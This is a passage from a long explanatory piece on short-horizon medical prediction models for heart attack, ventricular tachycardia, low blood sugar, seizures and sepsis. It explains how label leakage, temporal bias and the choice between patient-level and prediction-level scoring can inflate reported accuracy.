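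Hospital records also leave out many of the people for whom a warning would matter most. *Early diagnostic biomarkers for acute myocardial infarction* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two thirds of people who die within 28 days of a heart attack do so before they reach hospital. The MIMI team counted deaths from heart attack as well as admissions, but the Canadian influenza study counted only admissions, so it missed anyone who died at home. A model trained on admissions alone would count those people as never having had a heart attack.

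People have more tests when they feel ill. The heart model in *MedM2T* (2025) predicts admissions for cardiovascular disease within 90 days of an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). It uses records only from patients who were ill enough to be admitted to hospital for something in that time, and many of them probably had the recording because a doctor was already worried. The model may be good at identifying which of these patients have heart disease, but that is a different task from finding the one person in 4,950 who feels well today and will have a heart attack this week.

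## When does short-horizon prediction work?

Models often rank patients better over days than over years, and in a few areas of medicine short forecasts are good enough to be useful. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 2.8 million lab results from 3,905 people with ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma (a bone marrow cancer). The model estimates whether a patient will develop any of 162 complications within two years. The researchers then tested it over shorter periods. Across all complications, its AUROC was 0.682 for diagnoses within 10 days and 0.644 for diagnoses within 730 days. For cardiovascular disease, the drop was larger, from 0.787 to 0.682.

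The 730-day figure includes the patients who were diagnosed in the first ten days, so the model probably ranked the later cases worse than 0.644 suggests. The short-horizon figures are also uncertain, because the test group had only 390 patients. So few of them died early that the researchers couldn't evaluate predictions of death at horizons shorter than about 50 days.

*EHR-R1* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a language model trained on a Boston hospital's records. For deaths in intensive care, the AUROC was 0.990 at a one-day horizon and 0.961 at a 14-day horizon. The other language models they tested also did worse at longer horizons.

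Comparing results from separate studies reveals little about the effect of the prediction horizon when the models and patients also differ. For example, the review *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* cites a higher AUROC for predicting atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) within five years (0.909) than within 30 days (0.87), but the two figures come from different models tested on different patients.

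Ranking probably improves close to the event because measurements are fresher and many acute events have already begun, and are partly visible, before anyone records them. A patient who will die in intensive care tomorrow often has failing organs today, while one who will die in two weeks may still look much like the patients who recover. The cancer model's AUROC for type 2 diabetes fell especially steeply as the horizon lengthened, and doctors diagnose that disease from blood sugar, one of the model's 39 inputs.

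### New diagnoses and repeated ones

Some of the apparent success at short horizons comes from predicting that patients will have the same illnesses again. In *Risk Horizons*, Qu and Färber (2026) used the records of 34,775 hospital patients to predict the diagnoses, procedures and drugs recorded at each patient's next visit. Recall (also called sensitivity) was 0.646 for diagnoses already in the patient's record and 0.084 for new ones.

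New diagnoses made up 71.8% of the total, so recall across all diagnoses works out to about 0.24. If 71.8% had been repeats instead, recall would be about 0.49, even though the model would be no better at predicting either kind.

Repetition can contribute a lot to short-horizon prediction. When each method could name ten diagnoses, copying them from the patient's last visit gave a recall of 0.190, compared with 0.195 for the basic version of Qu and Färber's model. A version that used a language model to reorder the candidate diagnoses reached 0.306.

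Qu and Färber describe a patient with chronic kidney disease and a history of cancer. The model predicted acute kidney failure and an irregular heart rhythm, both reasonable guesses, but the patient fell at home and broke a bone in the face.

Heart attack models can have the same problem. If a hospital records an old heart attack again at a follow-up visit, a model can appear to predict a new one when it has only identified someone who had a heart attack last month. A model for patients who have never had a heart attack needs to be tested on first heart attacks only.

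Short-horizon prediction still has an advantage when the test is restricted to first diagnoses. Neeley, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TEDDY*, trained a model on the diagnoses of 1.6 million children at a Texas hospital. They counted only the first time a diagnosis appeared in a child's record, and compared each child with others of the same sex and similar age. They took each prediction before giving the model any of that day's diagnoses. The table gives the median AUROC across conditions, by time from prediction to diagnosis.

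| Time until first diagnosis | All eligible children | Same children throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.718 | 0.869 |
| Under one month | 0.761 | 0.832 |
| 1–6 months | 0.704 | 0.794 |
| 6–12 months | 0.675 | 0.760 |
| 1–2 years | 0.636 | 0.730 |
| Over two years | 0.597 | 0.644 |

The right-hand column is the better evidence because, for each condition, it follows the same children as diagnosis approaches. Their AUROC rises at every step. Values in that column are higher partly because it includes only children with records going back more than two years. Disease also begins before the first diagnosis. A child may wheeze for months before a doctor records "asthma", and those months leave traces in the record.

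### Two weeks of heartbeats

The best example of predicting a dangerous heart event over a short horizon is a study of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Laurent Fiorina, Tanner Carbonati and colleagues published it in the *European Heart Journal* on 30 March 2025, according to SciTechDaily. Doctors call ventricular tachycardia sustained if it lasts at least 30 seconds at 100 beats a minute or more. It can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood.

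One study collected 247,254 electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings from six countries, each about 14 days long, from adults whose doctors had ordered monitoring. Its model used the first 24 hours of each recording, which had to be free of sustained ventricular tachycardia, to predict whether an episode would occur in the next 13 days. Episodes occurred in 1,104 recordings, or about 0.45%.

The model has three inputs, all from a single ECG lead apart from the patient's age and sex:

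- Age, sex and 19 measurements, such as the variability of the heart rate and the share of beats that are premature ventricular beats (early beats that start in the lower chambers).
- A heart rate density plot, which is a picture of the whole day with time on one axis and heart rate on the other. Separate layers show normal beats, premature ventricular beats and premature beats from the upper chambers.
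- The raw waveform. During training, the researchers drew 180 ten-second strips at random from each recording and kept them in order.

The measurements and the density plot show how often possible triggers occur. The waveform can show damage or abnormal conduction in the heart muscle, even when the rhythm is normal. A separate neural network processes each input, and a final stage combines the results into one probability.

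The researchers tested the model internally on later recordings from the same sources and externally on recordings from two other monitoring companies, one American and one Czech. They compared it with a logistic regression that used age, sex and five standard ECG measurements.

| | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.957 | 0.948 |
| Sensitivity | 70.6% | 66.1% |
| Specificity | 97.7% | 97.0% |
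| PPV | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| AUROC of the regression | 0.845 | 0.847 |

In the internal test, the model had a likelihood ratio of about 31, nearly four times that of the imaginary wristband. The model caught about 139 of 197 cases and raised about 1,000 false alarms, or about seven for each true alarm. Across the two tests, the rhythm turned into ventricular fibrillation in ten recordings, and the model identified nine of them.

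The external sensitivity is less certain than it appears in the table. In the paper's breakdown by age, the model detected 63.4% of 41 cases in younger adults and 45.2% of 62 cases in people aged 65 or over. Together, that is 54 of 103 cases, or 52%, and the breakdown by sex gives the same total. Specificity is higher in the breakdowns, so the researchers may have used a stricter threshold there.

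Much of the predictive signal is easy to measure. In the internal test, premature ventricular beats made up a median of 12% of all beats in people who later had sustained ventricular tachycardia, compared with 0.6% in everyone else. Prediction may also have been easier because some patients had had ventricular tachycardia before. Across the two tests, doctors had ordered 35 of the 300 recordings with an episode because of ventricular tachycardia, compared with fewer than 1% of the other recordings. The study doesn't separate first episodes from repeats.

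### An AUROC of 0.970 for the next hour

The internal AUROC rose as the horizon shortened, from 0.957 over 13 days to 0.960 over three days and 0.970 over the next hour. For the one-hour test, the researchers gave the model the 24 hours of recording that ended within an hour of the first episode. For people who had no episode, they kept the original score from the first day.

This shows that the model gives higher scores as an episode approaches, but not how an hourly alarm would perform. An hourly alarm would score each patient 312 times over 13 days, nearly always in hours with no episode to follow, but the test used only one score for each patient without an episode.

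At the study's event rate, a first episode begins in about 1 of every 69,000 patient-hours. If the hourly model caught 90% of episodes and kept its specificity of 97.7%, only about 1 alarm in 1,800 would come in the hour before a first episode. (Some of the others would be early warnings of an episode later in the fortnight.)

In an editorial accompanying the study, K. C. Siontis and P. A. Friedman asked in their title whether such predictions are "far-reaching or too far to reach". The study gives several grounds for doubt. It used old recordings, and nobody acted on the predictions. The researchers left out recordings that ended early without an episode, which raised the base rate and therefore the PPV. They had almost no information on what happened to the patients afterwards. In the internal test, about 42% of the episodes had a maximum rate below 150 beats a minute, and many such episodes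 would not have been fatal. Cardiologs, the company that analyses the recordings, provided the database and staff for the study, and the algorithm is patented.

*Application of machine learning to predict timing of ventricular tachycardia onset* (2026) describes a model that uses 30-second segments of bedside monitor signals to predict an episode of ventricular tachycardia several seconds ahead. The model is meant to improve on hospital alarms that go off only once an episode has started and are often false.

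### Blood sugar, heart failure and seizures

Low blood sugar is one of the easiest acute events to forecast. People with diabetes can wear a sensor under the skin that estimates their glucose every five minutes. Dave and colleagues (2021) used more than 1.6 million readings from 112 patients to predict lows 30 and 60 minutes ahead. Their model had a sensitivity above 91% and a specificity above 90% at both horizons. If a low follows 5% of readings, those figures give a PPV of about 32%, or roughly two false alarms for each true one.

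Low blood glucose is easier to predict over short horizons because the sensor measures glucose, the quantity that defines the event. Glucose usually passes through 90 and 80 mg/dL before it drops below 70, the usual threshold for a low, so a model can predict many lows by extending the recent trend.

Worsening heart failure gives a longer warning because fluid builds up over days or weeks as the heart weakens, changing the heart sounds, the breathing rate and the electrical resistance of the chest. HeartLogic, software for some implanted defibrillators (devices that can shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm), combines these signals with heart rate and activity. Boehmer and colleagues (2017) tested it over 320 patient-years. It detected 70% of the 50 heart failure events, with a median warning of 34 days, and gave 1.47 unexplained alerts per patient per year. That is about 13 false alarms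 for each event detected, though each patient would get only about one every eight months.

Seizure forecasting relies on rhythms that differ from person to person. In many people with epilepsy, bursts of abnormal brain activity between seizures rise and fall in frequency over cycles of days or weeks, and seizures cluster at certain points in the cycle. Proix and colleagues (2021) used data from implanted brain electrodes to estimate the risk of a seizure in the next 24 hours. These forecasts beat chance for 103 of the 157 people in the validation group, and forecasts made three days ahead beat chance for 61.

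An earlier device gave patients live seizure warnings over a horizon of minutes to hours. Cook and colleagues (2013) implanted it in 15 people, and it performed well enough to switch on the warnings in ten of them, with estimated sensitivities from 65% to 100%. Sensitivity alone means little, because a warning light that stayed on all day would catch every seizure. Researchers therefore also measure the share of time a patient spends under warning, and compare the device's sensitivity with that of a light that comes on at random for the same share of time.

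### What heart attack forecasting lacks

All of these forecasts depend on a change before the event. Glucose falls, fluid builds up, or premature beats become frequent. Researchers are looking for other such signs in heart rhythm. *Automatic measurement of short-term variability of repolarization on human intracardiac electrograms* describes beat-to-beat variation in how the heart muscle recovers electrically as an important marker of instability.

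Nobody has found an equally reliable change in the days before a first heart attack. The MIMI team searched the blood for one and found little, and a plaque may have no measurable effect a few days before it ruptures. Once the artery closes, the ECG shifts markedly. The AngelMed Guardian, an implanted device approved in the United States in 2018, detects this shift and alerts the patient. The alert can get someone to hospital sooner, but the heart attack has usually begun by then.

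The sensor also has to take readings often enough to catch the change as it happens. Glucose sensors take several readings during a fall that lasts half an hour, while daily summaries are enough for heart failure. For heart attacks, a yearly blood test is far too infrequent. Smartwatches take readings often enough, since they can follow the pulse all day and some can record an ECG on demand, but an inflamed plaque may not affect the pulse or the ECG until it starts to block blood flow.

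As of late 2026, the most relevant wearable results concerned heart rhythm, not blocked arteries. *Artificial intelligence–enhanced wearable technology enables ventricular arrhythmia prediction* (Kolk and Tjong, 2024) reports on a study in which people with implanted defibrillators wore movement sensors day and night for a year. The analysis covered 277 patients and 56 dangerous rhythms that the defibrillators detected and treated. Unusually regular sleep and fewer bouts of daily activity were associated with higher risk. A model using 28 days of movement data had an AUROC of 0.74, well below that of the ECG model, and was tested only within the same group of patients.

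ECGs from watches may do better. The 2023 review of ECG models cites an AUROC of 0.925 for predicting cardiac arrest within 24 hours from a single-lead ECG, the kind a watch can record. But *Near-term prevention of sudden cardiac death* (2026), a French commentary from April, describes smartwatch monitoring as a prospect that is many steps away from wide use.

A higher base rate also helps. During the 13 days of monitoring, patients were about 12 times as likely to have sustained ventricular tachycardia as the 58-year-old was to have a heart attack over the same period. In the HeartLogic test, heart failure events occurred at about 0.3% per patient per week, 15 times his weekly risk of a heart attack. For the patients with movement sensors, the weekly rate of dangerous rhythms was about 0.6%, 30 times his risk.

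Groups with a heart attack risk that high are hard to find. Even the most dangerous-looking plaques in PROSPECT did not reach these rates. It would be a remarkable scientific result if a heart attack model matched the ventricular tachycardia model's likelihood ratio of 31, but an alarm would still raise the 58-year-old's risk for the week to only about 1 in 160.

Finally, a model needs many recorded events to learn from. Someone with diabetes may have several episodes of low blood sugar in a week, and someone with epilepsy may have enough seizures for a model to learn that person's own cycle. A model predicting a person's first heart attack can learn only from other people's heart attacks, and the warning signs, if any, may differ from person to person.

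This is the condition that heart attack research could most easily meet, because a wearable records every week, whereas a blood sample captures a single moment. If 100,000 people like the 58-year-old wore one for a year, about 1,000 of them would have a heart attack, and the sensor would have recorded the week before each one. Researchers could compare that week with earlier weeks from the same person, as in a case-crossover study, though they might still find no difference.

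## Is the model forecasting the event or noticing that clinicians already suspect it?

A glucose sensor or heart monitor measures only the patient's body, but a hospital record also shows which tests doctors ordered and which drugs nurses gave. A model can learn from those as easily as from a pulse. A patient who has just had antibiotics and a blood test for bacteria is far more likely than most patients to have sepsis. A model that raises its score at that moment is right about the risk, but the doctor who ordered the test and the drugs already suspected sepsis.

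Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs include information that exists only because the event has happened or because someone already suspects it. (The "label" is the outcome that the model learns to predict.) An order for a troponin test would be an obvious leak in a model that predicts heart attacks, because doctors request the test when they think a patient may be having one. A model that used those orders to predict heart attacks over the next 24 hours would have a high AUROC, but it would mostly be detecting that a doctor already suspected one.

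### One morning on a ward

Suppose a 66-year-old woman is recovering from bowel surgery when an infection starts to spread.

| Time | What happens | What an alarm would add |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Her pulse and breathing rate start to rise | Up to three hours' head start on treatment |
| 08:00 | A nurse finds her drowsy and calls a doctor, who suspects sepsis | Very little |
| 08:30 | The doctor orders a blood culture (a test for bacteria) and a lactate test (a sign of tissues short of oxygen) | Nothing new |
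| 09:00 | The nurse gives antibiotics | Nothing new |
| 10:00 | A blood result shows that her kidneys are failing, and she now meets the formal criteria for sepsis | Nothing new |

A computer can apply the formal criteria to the record, so the official onset comes only when the last required item arrives. Many studies count any alarm before that time as an early warning. An alarm at 09:30 would therefore count as a success with half an hour of lead time, even though the patient had already received antibiotics. Only an alarm before 08:00 could have led to much earlier treatment.

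Even a small head start might help. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

Removing antibiotics and test orders from the inputs reduces leakage but may not eliminate it. A worried nurse measures blood pressure more often, and a model can use the extra readings as a sign of that worry. The model in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* had an input for each measurement showing whether it was missing, so it had information about what staff had chosen to check.

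### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes the electronic record software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model is a form of logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 20 minutes. Its inputs included antibiotics, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

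In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUROC of only 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model. At the hospital's alert threshold, sensitivity was 33% and PPV was 12%. Epic had reported better results, and one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, said the company's analysis wasn't wrong. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Epic told TechTarget that the model was meant to find patients clinicians might otherwise miss, and that it could identify sepsis up to four hours before they did.

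To test that claim, researchers need to know how well the model ranks patients before anyone suspects sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 adult hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 (4.9%). They counted a case as sepsis if the patient's record met either of two official American definitions.

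The researchers treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria, so the sequence in the invented example is typical. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues calculated the AUROC from each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier and recalculated it.

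| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the blood culture order | 0.53 | not given | 5.9% |
| Before the first order of any of the four kinds | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient had met the criteria, so it measures recognition as well as forecasting. In the last row, PPV is about the same as the base rate, so staff would have found sepsis about as often by picking patients at random.

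In the first result, the model had an AUROC of 0.87 and a sensitivity of 79%. Becker's Hospital Review misreported the AUROC, saying the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time.

Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the model's inputs unintentionally encode clinicians' suspicions (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*). The results by type of order support her. Doctors often order a blood culture because they strongly suspect sepsis, and using only scores from before that order removed most of the model's ability to rank patients. Using only scores from before the fluid order hardly changed the AUROC (0.61).

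Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole fall, though. Before the first order, patients are at an earlier stage of illness and the model has less data. Records had a median of 22 lab and medication orders at that point, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. The researchers also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 before patients met the criteria to 0.51 before the first order.

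That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. On this rough comparison, more than half of the fall in Epic's model would have happened even if its inputs had included no orders. That share is uncertain because nursing scores can also reflect suspicion. But before staff began to act, neither model could pick out the patients who would develop sepsis. This suggests both that the early signs in these records were weak and that Epic's model relied on clinicians.

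The AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, and the evaluation method may partly explain it. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, enough time for about 15 scores. The median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours, enough time for about 258 scores. A patient with more scores has more chances of a high one, so including scores from the whole stay for patients without sepsis would make their risk look higher than it was.

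Orders are also an imperfect sign of suspicion. If a doctor ordered a lactate test for another reason, the study discarded scores that could still have helped. It also counted scores that came too late if a doctor suspected sepsis well before ordering anything.

In response, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published benefits. These included antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use, and 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis. Both sides could be right, because an alert can speed up care by prompting staff to act on a suspicion they already have.

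But the evidence for fewer deaths is weak. The 44% figure comes from a study that compared patients before and after the alert's introduction and used billing codes to identify sepsis. Dutta and colleagues point out that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to detect milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment did not improve. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the model that found no improvement in the timing of antibiotics.

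The second version of Epic's model, which hospitals train on their own records, did much better in the study by Wong and colleagues, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians placed their first order.

### When does sepsis begin?

All of these results depend on when the researchers think sepsis began. No single test can date it, so they infer the time from the patient's record. Most use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and a worsening of at least two points on an organ failure scale. They usually assume a clinician suspected an infection if the record shows both a culture and antibiotics.

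The clinician's suspicion is therefore part of the outcome as well as a possible input. If nobody recognises a patient's sepsis and nobody orders a culture or antibiotics, the patient doesn't count as a sepsis case under Sepsis-3, and a correct alert from the model would count as a false alarm. Epic says its model is meant to find these patients, but a test against Sepsis-3 can't show how many of them it catches. One of the definitions in the Michigan study does not require treatment, and 228 of the study's 3,766 sepsis cases had none of the four orders.

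Clinicians may also want to act hours before the official onset of sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave descriptions of eight real sepsis cases to 153 clinicians at three medical centres. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before onset as defined by Sepsis-3 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8).

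Even a perfect forecast of Sepsis-3 could therefore come too late. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* uses a public dataset that labels patients as positive from six hours before the recorded onset. For the average case in the survey, an alarm at the start of that period would come an hour after clinicians would have given antibiotics.

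The 7.0 hours may overstate how quickly clinicians act in practice, because someone reading a short case description doesn't have a ward full of other patients to think about. The median in the Michigan records was much shorter, at 55 minutes, although that study used different definitions and a quarter of the antibiotic orders came more than 11 hours before the criteria were met.

A model's measured performance also depends on the definition of sepsis. For about six months in 2024, Dutta and colleagues ran the second Epic model at a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States without showing its scores to clinicians. They then compared the scores from 198,494 hospital visits with three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, which was used to train the model; SEP-1, which is the basis for reporting on hospital quality; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which is a public health definition.

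| Definition | Cases | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC | PPV | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The AUROC was highest for SEP-1, although the model was not trained on that definition. SEP-1 dates the onset latest, which gives the model more data and the illness more time to become visible. The later onset may explain the order of the AUROCs, but the definitions also select different patients, and three results are too few to separate the two effects. PPV was highest for Sepsis-3, which had the most cases.

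Dutta and colleagues repeated the Michigan test by removing scores that came after clinicians' orders. For Sepsis-3, AUROC did not fall when they kept only scores from before the blood culture or antibiotic order. This offers limited reassurance, because the restriction could remove very few scores when they defined Sepsis-3 onset as the time of the culture or antibiotics.

Keeping only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. But the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the remaining patients had a higher base rate, so the fall in AUROC may come partly from a change in which patients the test included.

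### Counting back from the event

Researchers can also exaggerate a model's accuracy through their choice of when to collect data. In a case-control study, they compare people who have had the event (cases) with people who haven't (controls). They can count back from the date of the event for cases, but they have to choose a date for controls.

*Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting problem temporal bias. If people change gradually as an event approaches, cases and controls will differ most in data from just before the event. But a doctor sees patients at all stages and doesn't know who is about to have the event.

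Yuan and colleagues' main heart attack example is lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood. INTERHEART, a large international study, compared blood from controls with blood taken from patients who had arrived at hospital with a heart attack. Yuan and colleagues asked how strong the link between lipoprotein(a) and heart attack would have looked if researchers had tested the patients at random times before it happened.

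No measurements from before the heart attacks were available, so the researchers simulated them from the published results for 4,441 Chinese patients and their controls. They gave each simulated patient a healthy starting level and a higher level on the day of the heart attack, joined the two with a gradual curve, and picked a random point along it. Depending on the curve and the starting level, the link between the level and heart attacks was 17% to 64% as strong as in the original data. It stayed near full strength only if the level jumped at the beginning and then remained high.

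The simulation shows how large the bias could be, but lipoprotein(a) is a questionable example. Inheritance strongly influences a person's level, and a measurement that never changes can't produce temporal bias. Yuan and colleagues reply that levels do vary. Among 7,128 hospital patients with repeated tests, levels typically varied by 12.2 mg/dl within one person, compared with an average level of 49.4 mg/dl. But the simulation assumes that levels rise before a heart attack, and this variation doesn't show that they do.

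The point about prediction windows doesn't depend on lipoprotein(a). Suppose a model learns to distinguish people six months before a heart attack from healthy controls. Its developers might say it detects heart attacks six months ahead. But if the warning signs are equally strong throughout the final year, the model will also flag people who are seven or eleven months away. About half of the future heart attack patients it flags during that year will be more than six months from their heart attack.

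The MIMI study avoided this problem by counting forward from the day each person gave blood. The one-hour test of the ventricular tachycardia model did not avoid it, and part of the model's high AUROC may come from differences in timing between the data for cases and non-cases.

The choice of when to score control patients also affects the measured performance of sepsis models. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, researchers scored patients with sepsis six hours before onset and patients without it (controls) six hours before their data ended. The controls' data often ended just before discharge, when most were stable. Scoring the controls at times comparable with the sepsis cases lowered the AUROC by 0.14 in American data but made little difference in data from Berlin.

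Yuan and colleagues used childbirth to test how a biased model performs on ordinary patients, because the length of pregnancy is well known. They took insurance records for 30,000 women who gave birth in 2015 and 30,000 similar women who didn't. They trained one set of models on records made three months before each birth, when the mothers were about six months pregnant. These models did well on new women whose records came from the same point in pregnancy.

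The researchers then used the models to predict, from everyone's January records, who would give birth that year. Performance collapsed because most women who gave birth in the last three months of the year had not been pregnant in January, or only just, and the models confidently classed them as controls. Models trained on January records did better because their training reflected how little those records could show about births late in the year. A more powerful model didn't help, since a neural network beat logistic regression in the artificial test but did worse in the realistic one.

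Temporal bias can also make studies disagree. A Spanish study of the past year's diet found fewer heart attacks among the people who ate the most olive oil, but an Italian study of the past two years' diet did not. Yuan and colleagues simulated both designs with records from nearly 100,000 American nurses. The protective effect appeared with a one-year period, but with two years it reached statistical significance in only 41% of the simulated studies.

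The simplest remedy is to choose a start date that a doctor could know at the time, such as a birthday or the first of January, and follow everyone from that date. Researchers who need a case-control design can instead take data from cases at random times before the event, provided the sampling period starts before the disease did.

### Hours, decades and undiagnosed disease

The seven-hour gap in the clinicians' survey is longer than a six-hour prediction horizon, but an error of that size would put only about 1 in 12,500 heart attacks on the wrong side of a ten-year cutoff.

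Clinicians' suspicion also has less influence on a ten-year score, because doctors at a routine check-up don't order tests in response to a heart attack that is still years away.

Long-range models have a similar problem because some people who enter a study as healthy already have the disease. It may be undiagnosed, or the diagnosis may be missing from their record. For example, a man with chest pain might be waiting for a heart scan on the day a model scores him. If the model uses his referral as an input and he is diagnosed with heart disease a month later, the model will seem to have predicted a new illness.

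For example, suppose 500 of 10,000 people are first diagnosed with heart disease within ten years. Fifty of them are already under investigation at the start and are diagnosed within three months. The model ranks each of these 50 above 98% of the people who stay well, and ranks the other 450 above 75% of them on average. The ten-year AUROC is about 0.77, only slightly higher than the 0.75 it would be without the 50.

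The same model appears far better over three months. If the other 450 diagnoses are spread evenly over the decade, only about 11 come in the first three months, so the 50 people already under investigation make up most of the cases, and the AUROC is about 0.94. Almost all of the apparent improvement comes from patients whose doctors already suspected heart disease.

Researchers can check whether a model is picking up clinicians' existing suspicions by leaving a gap after each prediction and counting only later diagnoses. Zhu and colleagues left at least a year in their stricter test, which may partly explain its lower AUROC, although more distant diagnoses are harder to predict anyway. A forecast for the coming week can't include a year-long gap, so its developers have to find out what each patient's doctor suspected on the day of the prediction.

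## How should a forecast that updates every few minutes be scored?

Even if doctors' suspicions don't affect a sepsis model's scores, the model can look accurate or nearly useless depending on how researchers count its alerts. This is rarely a problem for a ten-year score, which makes one prediction per person, but a hospital model that updates every 15 minutes makes 192 predictions during a two-day stay.

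Researchers evaluate these forecasts in two main ways. A patient-level analysis gives each hospital stay a single result, usually by checking whether the patient's highest score crossed the alert threshold. A prediction-level analysis treats every score as a separate forecast and checks whether the event followed within the prediction horizon.

### Five patients over two days

Suppose a model scores each of five patients every four hours from arrival and stops scoring a patient once sepsis begins. Each score estimates the risk that sepsis will begin within the next eight hours, and every score above the threshold produces an alert.

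| Patient | Outcome | Scores | Alerts | Alerts in the eight hours before sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sepsis at hour 42 | 11 | 9 (every score from hour 8) | 2 |
| B | Sepsis at hour 30 | 8 | 1 (hour 28) | 1 |
| C | No sepsis | 12 | 6 (hours 12 to 32) | 0 |
| D | No sepsis | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| E | No sepsis | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 55 | 16 | 3 |

At the patient level, the model flagged A, B and C, and two of the three developed sepsis, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 67%. At the prediction level, 3 of the 16 alerts were correct, so the PPV is 19%. The PPV is lower at the prediction level because the base rate is lower. Two of the five patients (40%) developed sepsis, but only four of the 55 scores (7%) fell in the eight hours before sepsis. Specificity is higher at the prediction level, at 75% compared with 67%.

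A's first seven alerts count as false even though A did develop sepsis. A nurse who responded to the first one would have been 34 hours early and would probably have found nothing to treat.

B's only alert may have come after treatment began, yet both methods count it as correct. Patient-level analysis is especially prone to this error because patients who are getting sicker tend to score highest near the end.

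Some studies combine the two methods. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, a 2019 paper on intensive care, reports the share of events caught by an alarm and the share of alarms followed by an event within eight hours. In the example, these would be 100% and 19%. *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) adds the time from the first alarm to the event, because the share of events caught doesn't show how early the alarms came.

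### More scores, more chances of a false alarm

If a patient who never develops sepsis has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-day stay is 40%. A patient-level false alarm rate therefore depends on how long patients stay as well as on the model.

The effect is large in hospitals. In Edelson and colleagues' comparison of early warning scores, the National Early Warning Score reached its lower alert threshold in 6% of observations but in 32% of hospital stays. Sensitivity also rose, from 52% per observation to 84% per stay, because patients who deteriorated had more chances to cross the threshold too.

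Epic's first model looks better when patients without sepsis go home quickly, so long stays among these patients may have made it look worse in the Michigan study.

The choice of prediction times can change which model scores best. Lauritsen and colleagues trained five types of model on the same hospital data under several schemes for choosing those times. When they made each prediction a fixed time before sepsis began, the best AUROC was 0.906. When they made predictions at regular intervals throughout the stay, as a hospital would, the best AUROC was 0.756. The AUPRC fell from 0.466 to 0.007, largely because there were 750 non-cases per case instead of 15. Extra trees, a method that averages many partly random decision trees, had the best AUROC under the first scheme and the worst, 0.566, under the second.

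### One sepsis model scored both ways

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. The study used 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals between August and October 2024, and 1,049 of those stays (3.3%) included sepsis. The model ran silently, so its scores could not affect care, and the hospitals had not retrained it on their own patients.

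For the patient-level analysis, the researchers took each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and everyone else's highest score from the whole stay. For the prediction-level analysis, they checked every patient hourly, starting two hours after admission. At each check, they took the highest score from the past two hours and looked for sepsis in the next eight hours.

| | Patient level | Prediction level |
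|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The patient-level sensitivity was 62%, and the median lead time for the cases the model caught was two hours.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level result is biased. Nobody can identify the eight hours before sepsis until they know when it began, and any false alert earlier in that patient's stay isn't counted. The sensitivity also covers eight hours while the specificity covers a whole stay, so an AUROC that combines them doesn't match any decision a clinician makes.

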